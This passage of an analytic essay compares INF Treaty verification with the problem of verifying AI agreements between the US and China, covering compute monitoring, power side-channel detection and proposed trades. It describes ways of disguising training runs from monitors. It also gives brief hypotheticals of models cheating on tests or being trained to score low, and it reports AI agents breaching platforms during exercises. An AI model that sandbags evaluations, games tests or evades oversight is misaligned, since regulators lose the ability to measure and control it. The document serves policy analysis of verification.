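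President Putin also thought the original bargain had been unfair. In 2017 he called it unilateral disarmament by the Soviet Union, because the United States had kept its sea- and air-launched missiles, which the Soviet Union then lacked. Russia now had such missiles too, and he presented them as restoring the balance. Russia could already use them to reach many of the 9M729's targets legally, which weakens the case that it needed the 9M729.

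American interest in the treaty later declined. In December 2017 the Trump administration still called it a pillar of international security, although it had begun research on a missile of its own and planned economic penalties for the companies involved in the 9M729. On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and China, which was building intermediate-range missiles and had never been a party.

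China helps to explain why the United States withdrew when it did, after accusing Russia of a violation for more than four years. But China's role does not show that the accusation was a pretext, as Russia claimed it was. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, counted more than 30 meetings with senior Russian officials about the violation since 2013. Ford (2020) argued in *The Politics of Arms Control* that staying in the treaty would have limited American forces while Russia's grew. But in 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, had said that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. Withdrawing also removed the legal limit on both countries.

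Losing interest in the treaty also gave Russia a motive to cheat, so the two explanations are compatible. Russia could have withdrawn openly with six months' notice, as the United States eventually did, but Coats argued that it preferred to keep the United States bound while secretly building the missile. Russia probably broke the treaty because it no longer thought the bargain worthwhile. Washington had less reason to try to save the treaty once it wanted missiles for use against China.

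By January 2019, Washington had told Moscow that its decision to leave the treaty was final, according to the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia, in Effort to Defuse U.S. Nuclear Dispute, Displays New Missile*. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February, both countries suspended the treaty, and it ended on 2 August.

### A moratorium without an agreed starting point

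In September 2019 Russia proposed that both sides make a political rather than legal promise not to deploy ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Russia was open to discussing verification, including for the 9M729. NATO refused immediately and repeated its demand that Russia eliminate that missile.

The two sides could not agree on which missiles a moratorium would cover. The press reported that a 9M729 battalion had four launchers, and Russia said each launcher held four missiles, which makes 16 missiles ready to fire per battalion. NATO believed Russia had several such battalions, so a moratorium would have left those missiles in place while the alliance had none. Russia did not count them because it said they could not fly 500 kilometres. The moratorium might still have been useful to NATO if verification had come first and covered the disputed missile, but Sokov thought Russia would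 never accept the open-ended checks NATO wanted.

Both sides nevertheless held back for a while. Russia said it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did, and NATO said it had no plans for new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. As with other informal restraints, the promises did not quite match. NATO's covered only nuclear missiles in Europe, while Russia's also depended on the United States not deploying conventional missiles in Asia.

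In April 2024 the US Army took its Typhon system, which fires Tomahawks from a launcher based on the Mk 41, to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there afterwards. In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon said its design was based on the RS-26. Russia had flown the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in 2012, which put it outside the INF Treaty's ban, and then twice flew it about 2,050 kilometres.

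In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium. Avaz's *Rusija ukida historijsku zabranu postavljanja nuklearnih raketa* reports that the foreign ministry blamed the movement of American launchers to Europe, the Philippines and Australia. Washington and its allies could reply that Russia had deployed the 9M729 years before those launchers moved and had already used the Oreshnik in war. In December 2025 Russia and Belarus announced that Oreshnik missiles were on duty in Belarus.

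In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry objected to launchers in Norway that it said could fire short- and medium-range missiles. Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026), from Russian state media, quotes the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, as saying that such deployments would "nullify the prerequisites" for constructive talks. Like the charge about Romania, this one concerns what a launcher could fire, not what anyone has seen in it.

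On 20 October Ryabkov said that Russia was paying attention to public American signals on arms control but saw no basis for resuming talks. The two governments also disagree about who should join any new nuclear agreement. The United States wants China included, and Russia says that Britain and France would then have to join as well, The Moscow Times reported in February 2026.

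## What could be identified and measured in AI

Washington and Moscow argued for years about the range of one missile, although inspectors could have learned a good deal by measuring its fuel tank and testing its engine. A trade over artificial intelligence (AI) might have to limit software, which has no size or weight and can be rewritten by its owner without changing anything a rival can photograph.

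Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because AI falls at the worst end of both their measures. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code, so a rival would need access to the inner workings to tell them apart. But armed forces and businesses are likely to use AI almost everywhere, so states would refuse even limited access, because it might reveal something about many other weapons and products.

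Their data set cannot test this prediction because it excluded technologies that merely improve a weapon's performance. It would have excluded AI, which CNAS describes as an enabling technology. The prediction extends a pattern found in five technologies, including drones and spacecraft, to a different kind of technology. It may still be right, but five cases, one of which produced an agreement, provide little evidence that the challenges are insurmountable.

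"AI" is also too broad to trade. The SALT negotiators limited silos and submarine tubes because satellites could count them, and did not try to limit rocketry as a whole. CNAS thinks a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that states might regulate particular uses. The things states could agree to limit differ greatly in what a rival could observe.

| Possible object | What an outsider can see | What it can be confused with | How fast it can change |
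|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Factories, sales, large buildings, cooling, power use | Other data centres or, if small, ordinary buildings | Months or years to build |
| Large training runs | Power use while the run lasts | Running a finished model, or other computing | Hours to start or stop |
| Model weights | Almost nothing | Any other data file | Minutes or hours to copy |
| Autonomy in weapons | The weapon and some of its behaviour | The same weapon under human control | One software update |
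| AI in nuclear command | Almost nothing | Older automation | One software update |

### Weapons that choose their own targets

A remotely piloted drone sends pictures to a person, who picks the target and gives the order to fire. An autonomous drone uses software to pick the target. Both need an airframe, a camera, a weapon and a small computer to keep them stable in flight. Both usually carry a radio, since the owner of an autonomous drone may still want to see its pictures or call it back. The two can therefore be the same aircraft with different software, and the owner could replace that software the day after an inspector examined it.

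Observers can't tell just from watching a drone fly whether a person or software chose its target. If the drone loses its radio link and still hits a moving vehicle, software probably guided the final approach, but a person may have chosen the vehicle before the link failed. If the link stays open, an outsider who cannot decode the signals won't know whether they contain orders or only video.

The techniques that worked for missiles are hard to apply to AI. Under SALT II, once a missile type had been tested with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher. This rule worked because the test was a long flight that a rival could track. But an engineer can test targeting software in a simulator, or on a range where the drone seems to be under human control. SALT II also relied on visible features that an aircraft needed for its task. Autonomous targeting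 needs a camera and a processor, but so do navigation and obstacle avoidance, so those parts don't show whether a drone can target autonomously.

Negotiators could instead copy the INF Treaty, which banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones so that nobody had to examine a warhead. A ban on all armed drones of a certain size would apply regardless of their software. But it would also take away remotely piloted weapons that many armies now depend on, and CNAS considers a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it.

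For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability. That helps only if the forbidden behaviour looks different from the permitted kind. A rule that a person must approve every strike doesn't meet this condition, because the explosion is the same whether or not someone approved it. A rule against attacking hospitals does, since investigators can establish what a drone hit without knowing who or what chose the target.

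### AI in nuclear command

In November 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), they also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control.

These limits are very different. Suppose software interprets radar data, estimates how many missiles are coming and recommends a response, and a president then has five minutes to decide. This arrangement meets the first limit, because a human still controls the decision, but breaks the second, because AI is part of the command system. The second limit also needs a definition of AI, because armed forces have used computers to process warnings of attack for decades.

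Outsiders could not check either limit. The equipment is in secret command posts, and a state that let a rival examine it would be showing the rival how to disable it. The limit on the final decision may hold anyway, because most leaders have their own reasons not to hand that decision to a machine. In the repeated game of the first section, a state that gains nothing by cheating will keep to a limit even if its rival could never catch it cheating. This reasoning fails if a government comes to believe that its leaders would be too slow to order a response, or too likely to die in the first strike.

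### Files that leave no trace

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

INF inspectors could watch crews blow up an SS-20 and know that the missile was gone. A government that deletes an AI model's file in front of inspectors shows only that it has deleted one copy. It could register the model beforehand by giving its rival a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file. Any exact copy would produce the same code, but changing a single weight would produce a different one while leaving the model practically unchanged. Inspectors would also have to find a copy before they could check it.

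States might still agree on where to keep model weights or who may use them, and monitor the buildings where they are kept. But once a state has trained and copied a model, its rival has few ways to reverse the result. Daley points out that if a forbidden training run is discovered through a monitoring regime only at that stage, the rival learns of it too late to stop it. Most proposals therefore focus on chips and training, which come earlier and are much larger.

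### Chips and the buildings that house them

Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could in principle follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. The Americans at Votkinsk had a similar advantage, because every large missile had to leave through one gate.

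Chips already in use are harder to trace. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. In a separate effort that covered only the largest sites, it located the buildings that held about 15 per cent of all the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, but that about a million, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each, might stay unaccounted for.

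Satellites can find a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That many H100s use about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same rooftop cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

Smaller sites are also similar in size to more legitimate data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, while between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. If a search included the smaller sites, most alarms would be false, as in the earlier example with 10,000 suspect sites.

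The figure of 10 megawatts comes from one researcher's test of an automatic image classifier. In a small sample, the classifier found every site larger than that and missed every smaller one. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, because they also have informants and intercepted messages. But the test did not involve a state trying to hide its sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

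This evidence weakens the claim that AI as a whole is impossible to identify. Judged by Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes, a large data centre is easy to tell from a warehouse because it has distinctive physical properties, but its purpose is hard to see because its owner can switch it from permitted to forbidden work within hours. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

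A trade that limited how many chips each side had, whatever they were for, would belong with the technologies that are distinguishable and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe found that states had agreed to limit many of those to some degree. A trade that limited only some uses of the chips would fall in the dead zone, with technologies that are widely used but hard to distinguish. Limiting the total number would be much more expensive, because it would also restrict hospitals, banks and software companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about switching chips off, and proposes checking what the chips are doing instead, so that permitted work can continue.

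### How the limit affects the search

Most proposed limits apply to the number of operations in a training run. Four draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations, so the strictest limit is a thousand times lower than the loosest. A lower limit is harder to verify because a smaller hidden site could break it.

The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.

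| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A state would need to hide nearly 100,000 chips, which would use around 100 megawatts, to break the highest limit within a year. It could break the lowest in a month with only 1,000 chips, in a building that satellites probably could not identify. The draft with the lowest limit also prohibits further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations, which the same 1,000 chips could perform in three days.

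Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites remain possible at lower limits. They also find that existing proposals focus more on known sites.

### Recognising a training run

Nuclear inspectors can test uranium to learn how far a state has enriched it. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre have no such test, because a chip that has done forbidden work looks the same as one that has not. However, a chip's electricity use reveals forbidden work while it is under way, so verifiers would have to measure continuously instead of visiting occasionally.

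A chip draws power differently when it trains a model than when it runs a finished one, which is called inference. During inference, the chip makes one pass through the model for each piece of output. During training it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so power use drops briefly in a recognisable way.

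In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other activities. Their software sorted recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not seen before.

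They also tried four ways of disguising training, and tested each with software that had learned from the other three. The software detected at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, until they added a rule aimed at the weight update, which raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

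A real verifier would not know every disguise in advance. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that does not need to, again on one H200:

1. The verifier gets temporary access to the chip and records its current during the work that the operator has declared.
2. Software learns what those recordings look like, and a separate set of recordings determines how large a departure counts as suspicious.
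3. The verifier then watches the chip and raises an alarm if three out of five consecutive readings look unlike the declared work.

Kimpson hid 188 short periods of training among declared inference, and the monitor caught them all, usually within about three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore most of these by looking for alarms on many chips at the same time, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Nobody has tried this on thousands of real chips.

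The method also depends on honest initial recordings. When Kimpson left a permitted activity out of them, the monitor raised the alarm almost constantly during that activity, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. When the recordings were corrupt, the monitor could miss hidden training. Running some known training as a test exposes only some of these faults. Kimpson did not test the method against an operator who studied the detector and adapted to it.

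### Measuring from outside the building

A meter on the cable that supplies the whole building would require much less access than a probe on every chip, and the operator could not easily tamper with it. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results. Power use falls by roughly 30 per cent in each pause, so the building's electricity use dips about once a second.

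Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter only has to take two readings a second.

A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per period would set off about three alarms a day at an honest site. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from a whole day, which cut the false alarm rate to about 0.1 per cent per site. Of the eight disguises they tried, the most effective hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87 per cent of those runs. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

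All the power data came from a computer simulation. The model of training power rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real data centre. Measuring a single chip would be a poor substitute, because the rhythm in power use comes mainly from many chips pausing together. The method also identifies training only by this rhythm, and some legitimate computing has a similar one.

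Power data is less useful for measuring how much computing took place than for identifying what kind it was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record would allow. Kimpson and colleagues describe such limits as weak if the operator is trying to cheat. If a verifier can account for 90 per cent of the electricity in a permitted 100-megawatt data centre, the other 10 megawatts could run 10,000 chips, which would perform 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

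Negotiators have a reason to prefer a ban on training at particular sites to a limit on the size of training runs. If a site may do no training at all, the rhythm of a training run is evidence of a violation. If small runs are allowed, that rhythm is expected, and the verifier has to work out how large the run is. The INF negotiators faced the same choice when they replaced a ceiling of 100 warheads with zero.

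### Checks that exist only on paper

Other proposals would put the checks inside the chip. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a design in which a secure processor monitors the data going in and out of each AI chip and blocks calculations that break the agreed rules. A group of states would have to approve any change to the rules, and the chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. Nobody has built this system at scale. Chips already in data centres would not have it, and it would have to withstand attacks by a state that has the chip in its own laboratory.

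Cryptography might let an operator prove that it had kept to the rules without revealing anything else. For now, such proofs take so much computing that they suit only narrow uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds more conventional methods, including security cameras, suppliers' records and checks for hidden rooms while a data centre is being built. These resemble methods that nuclear inspectors already use, but no rival states have tried them on each other's AI.

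### What the monitor would learn

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security also applies to measuring electricity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its weights or the text a user had typed. A probe that measures electrical current could therefore help a rival steal the model it was supposed to monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp's own method worked almost as well with 1/256 as many measurements, so verifiers could use a much slower probe, although its records may still contain secrets.

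Even simple reports that a site is following the rules can give away information if a rival collects enough of them. Daley argues that a series of such reports, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

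Daley recommends designing each check so that both sides can separate the answer about compliance from other information, and the monitored state can see what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley thinks no one has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement between hostile states.

### Why compute is an imperfect stand-in

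A limit on compute matters to a rival only because compute helps to produce capable models. The Washington Treaty similarly limited tonnage, which constrained a battleship's fighting power but didn't measure it. A ton of steel added roughly as much fighting power in 1932 as in 1922, but the same amount of compute produces better models as methods improve.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 50,000 next year and 6,250 after four years, if the training runs were equally long. A state could then train it at a site too small for satellites to recognise reliably, without exceeding the original limit. Negotiators could lower the limit each year, but they would have to agree on how fast methods were improving, and laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

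A state can also get more out of a model after training by letting it compute for longer on each problem. One simple way is to make several attempts. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem and someone can check the answers, ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

Daley notes that this kind of extra computing, which many newer models use to reason through a problem, can add capabilities without a new training run. The power monitors described above would not flag it, because inference counts as permitted work. A limit on the total number of chips would cover both training and inference, but it would also burden civilian users in the way already described.

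Training can also take place at several sites at once. Ten sites of 10,000 chips, connected by fast data links, might do the work of one site with 100,000. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that progress in distributed training could make it unsafe to exempt small clusters from monitoring. The verifier would have to find any secret sites. Even when the operator has declared them all, each site may be within its limit while the whole run exceeds the limit for a run. A counting rule could help, for example by adding together all the training one developer does in a month, whether or not it belongs to a single run. The rule would sometimes count several harmless runs as one large one, much as SALT II counted single-warhead missiles in MIRV launchers as MIRVed missiles.

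These problems make compute a worse measure each year, but Daley defends it for the near future as a warning sign, since the largest runs still need many chips, a lot of power and months of preparation. A warning sign can be valuable even if it doesn't measure the danger exactly. Compute is better suited to a trade in which states tell each other about large runs than to one in which they promise to stay equally capable.

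### One model, several scores

States could avoid the problem by limiting capability directly, but both sides would then have to agree on a numerical measure of it. That would be hard, because a model's score depends on how testers run the test and mark the answers.

Suppose rival states agreed to limit AI models by the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model might pass some tasks by cheating, for example by finding the answers instead of doing the work. With invented numbers, it might score 10 hours if those attempts count as failures and 100 hours if they count as successes. Under a 40-hour ceiling, the model would be legal by the first method and far over the limit by the second.

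Test results can depend on the software around a model as well as on the scoring. A test harness is the program that presents the tasks and passes the model's answers back, and it may also help the model keep track of its work. Suppose one model solves 60 per cent of the tasks with a standard harness and 95 per cent with its developer's own harness. The first figure is better for comparing models from different companies, but a rival worried about what the model can do would care more about the second.

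The INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem by limiting how far a cruise missile could fly, regardless of how far it had flown in tests. Engineers can calculate a missile's range from its fuel tank and engine, but nobody can calculate the highest score an AI model could reach with the best possible software, so a test score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Companies now try to get high scores, but under an agreed ceiling each government would want its own models to score low. It could choose a weak harness or train a model to do badly on the test. Its rival would demand the strongest harness available, which might require access to the model and the company's own tools. Governments could agree in advance on one harness and one scoring rule, as the naval powers agreed on standard displacement, but developers would then have a reason to improve whatever the test left out.

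Without a reliable measure, it is also hard to decide how often to check. Nuclear inspectors can estimate from a state's stocks and equipment how long it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb, and plan their visits around that time. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because researchers do not understand well enough how training compute turns into performance.

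## What the United States and China could trade on AI

The United States and China have already exchanged some promises about AI. These promises cover how people use AI and how the two governments talk about it, but none limits the AI that either country can build.

### Promises and talks so far

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on any verification. The paper calls this agreement the most important step.

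In September 2026 officials discussed AI again during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

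United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November and that Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the September round. Public reports do not establish whether the November round took place, and neither government appears to have announced any results.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety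 risks and keep AI under human control.

This promise covers far more decisions than the one from 2024 and is even harder to interpret. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes.

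The incident channel is more practical because it deals with something that has already happened. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

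A hotline doesn't limit any weapons, so it becomes part of a security trade only if each government accepts a duty to report incidents it would rather keep quiet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, says in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides also need to agree on how quickly to report, what to share and what happens if one of them doesn't.

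### What they say about slowing down

Neither government has offered to slow its own AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that "we have to watch it". Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

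Xi's public position is more favourable to cooperation but doesn't include a slowdown either. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he asked for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. A country can support both aims while training larger models as fast as it can.

The United States is also trying to slow China's AI development without China's consent. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. These controls may reduce China's computing power, but they are not a trade, because China has not agreed to them in exchange for anything.

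Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

### Trading secrecy for warning

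Daley's article of August 2026 works through a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above an agreed amount of computation before it started, and let the other side monitor it. They could still train models of any size, but each would give up the ability to do so in secret in return for warning of what its rival was doing.

Daley imagines a technical office run jointly by both countries. The process would work roughly like this:

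1. Each state passes laws that make its AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters keep records that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.
2. The joint office receives a narrow set of these records and compares them with lists of chips and other monitoring data.
3. If the evidence suggests an undeclared run, the office asks for managed access, meaning a visit or data request with restrictions that protect unrelated secrets.
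4. If the office finds a significant breach, under a definition that both states accepted beforehand, the consequences increase in steps. They might begin with closer inspection and go on to a loss of market access.

Besides the size of a training run, the monitoring could show a rival how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres do national security work. The rival might also learn how a leading laboratory organises its training, which is among the industry's most valuable commercial secrets.

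The process of investigating and stopping a hidden training run would have to be fast. Suppose the run takes 60 days, monitors have a 3 per cent chance of noticing it each day, and the process takes 30 days. To stop the run before it finishes, monitors must notice it in the first 30 days, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the process takes ten days, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. But if faster chips shorten the run to 30 days and the process still takes 30, the run will always finish before anyone can stop it.

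This process looks weak at both judging violations and punishing them. If both countries must approve a finding, the accused can block it, and the INF Treaty's commission had the same problem with the 9M729 missile. Daley accepts that no technical system can decide whom both sides would trust to judge ambiguous evidence. The threat of lost market access is less useful between countries that already restrict trade with each other. Washington, for example, cannot punish China by withholding chips it already refuses to sell.

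### When warning is worth having

Daley's bargain works only if both states prefer warning to secrecy. He thinks this is plausible if they expect AI development to continue, if neither believes a small lead will last, and if an emergency effort to catch up would harm them more than concealment would help them.

A simple calculation shows why the last condition matters. Let p be the chance that A makes the next major advance before B does. If A makes it in secret, A gains g and B pays c for an emergency effort to catch up. If B makes it first, the results are reversed. Suppose that warning removes both the gain and the cost. It is then worth

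(1 − p)c − pg to A, and pc − (1 − p)g to B.

These add up to c − g, whichever state is ahead. Warning therefore benefits the two states as a pair whenever a surprise hurts the victim more than it helps the other side. Each state's share of the benefit depends on who is ahead, as the table shows for the invented values c = 10 and g = 6.

| Chance that A is first | Value of warning to A | Value of warning to B |
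|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| 70% | −1.2 | 5.2 |
| 90% | −4.4 | 8.4 |

At 60 per cent, A still gains from the bargain, but only if the monitoring exposes secrets that A values at less than 0.4. A small lead can therefore make a state much less willing to accept inspectors, even if it still values warning.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley mainly argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. A state that fears espionage limits what monitors can see. The monitors are then less sure that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the monitors' doubts to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

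Better technology doesn't necessarily make monitoring easier. AI that can find a hidden training run in a mass of records can also find secrets in them, so the monitored state may offer less data when its rival asks for more.

Whether the loop prevents an agreement depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose A asks for ten more types of record, and B responds by withholding five others. A asks for five to replace them, B withholds two or three, and the requests soon shrink to nothing. If B instead withholds twelve for every ten that A requests, each round is larger than the last. Daley describes how the loop could work but doesn't estimate how strong these reactions would be, and nobody has tried to negotiate such an agreement.

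The history of arms control offers some evidence against the loop. Better seismology reduced the American demand for inspections in the test ban talks, and reciprocity did the same in the INF talks. But the test ban may be a poor guide, because seismometers recorded little apart from tremors, while a data centre's records could reveal much about its other work.

Besides keeping compliance data separate from other secrets, Daley suggests slowing the loop by having experts test possible ways of cheating under conditions agreed in advance. Independent teams would repeat the tests and publish how uncertain the results are. An opponent who claimed that a state could easily hide a training run would then have to address the test results. Sensitive tests would need a panel of experts who have security clearance or are trusted by both sides.

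American and Chinese scientists could also begin joint tests before their governments negotiate. An international group of seismologists did this for nuclear testing, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used many of the group's ideas. The seismologists took two decades, which Daley considers far too long for AI. He recommends short rounds of testing that experts can revise as the technology changes.

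### Three other trades

States could also limit conduct, pause development or exchange unlike things. The table compares these options with Daley's.

| Trade | What the states give up | What they get | What they reveal | After a suspected breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | Large runs in secret | Warning | Chip stocks and how they use them | Investigation, then closer inspection or lost market access |
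| Limits on conduct | Some uses, or untested releases | Fewer accidents and misunderstandings | Test results or records of decisions | Complaints, often without proof |
| Mutual pause | Larger models and some research | Time, and less fear of being overtaken | Most large-scale computing | The other state may resume development |
| Chips for monitoring | The US gives up some control over chips, and China some secrecy | The US gets information, and China gets computing power | How China uses the imported chips | The US stops deliveries |

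**Limits on conduct.** The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This may be the easiest trade to start, because Washington has already shown some interest. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

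A rival can see when a company releases a model publicly, so it could ask for evidence of testing. It would find it harder to detect a model that a laboratory or an army used only internally. The Hugging Face attack happened during a safety exercise, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented it. Testing rules would have to cover how companies contain a model during tests as well as what they test for.

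Such limits may also change little, because both countries have their own reasons to test models that could help hackers, just as most leaders have reasons to keep control of nuclear weapons. But the limits don't have to be legally binding to work, as Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out about arms control in general.

**A mutual pause.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research. Existing AI services could continue. The institute studies the risk that humans could lose control of AI far more capable than they are.

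Under the proposal, members would move most AI chips into declared data centres, and an unmonitored site could have no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The limit would make a hidden run at a small site very slow, but inspectors would have to track nearly every advanced chip. A ban on research would be even harder to check, since researchers can develop new methods with very little equipment.

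A pause would also favor whichever country is ahead when it starts. McGuire says that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which would give Beijing a reason to refuse, as the Soviet Union had with the missile freeze proposed in 1964. The coalition could let China catch up to an agreed level first, but then the United States would have to give up its lead. A pause makes most sense to governments that fear AI more than they fear each other, and neither government talks as if it does.

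**Chips for monitoring.** The United States could sell China better chips if China allowed checks on how it used them. Neither government appears to have proposed this. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of CNAS, may be the closest published proposal. It suggests that controls built into chips could allow narrower export restrictions. As in the 1972 trade over missile defences and launchers, each side could value what it received more than what it gave up.

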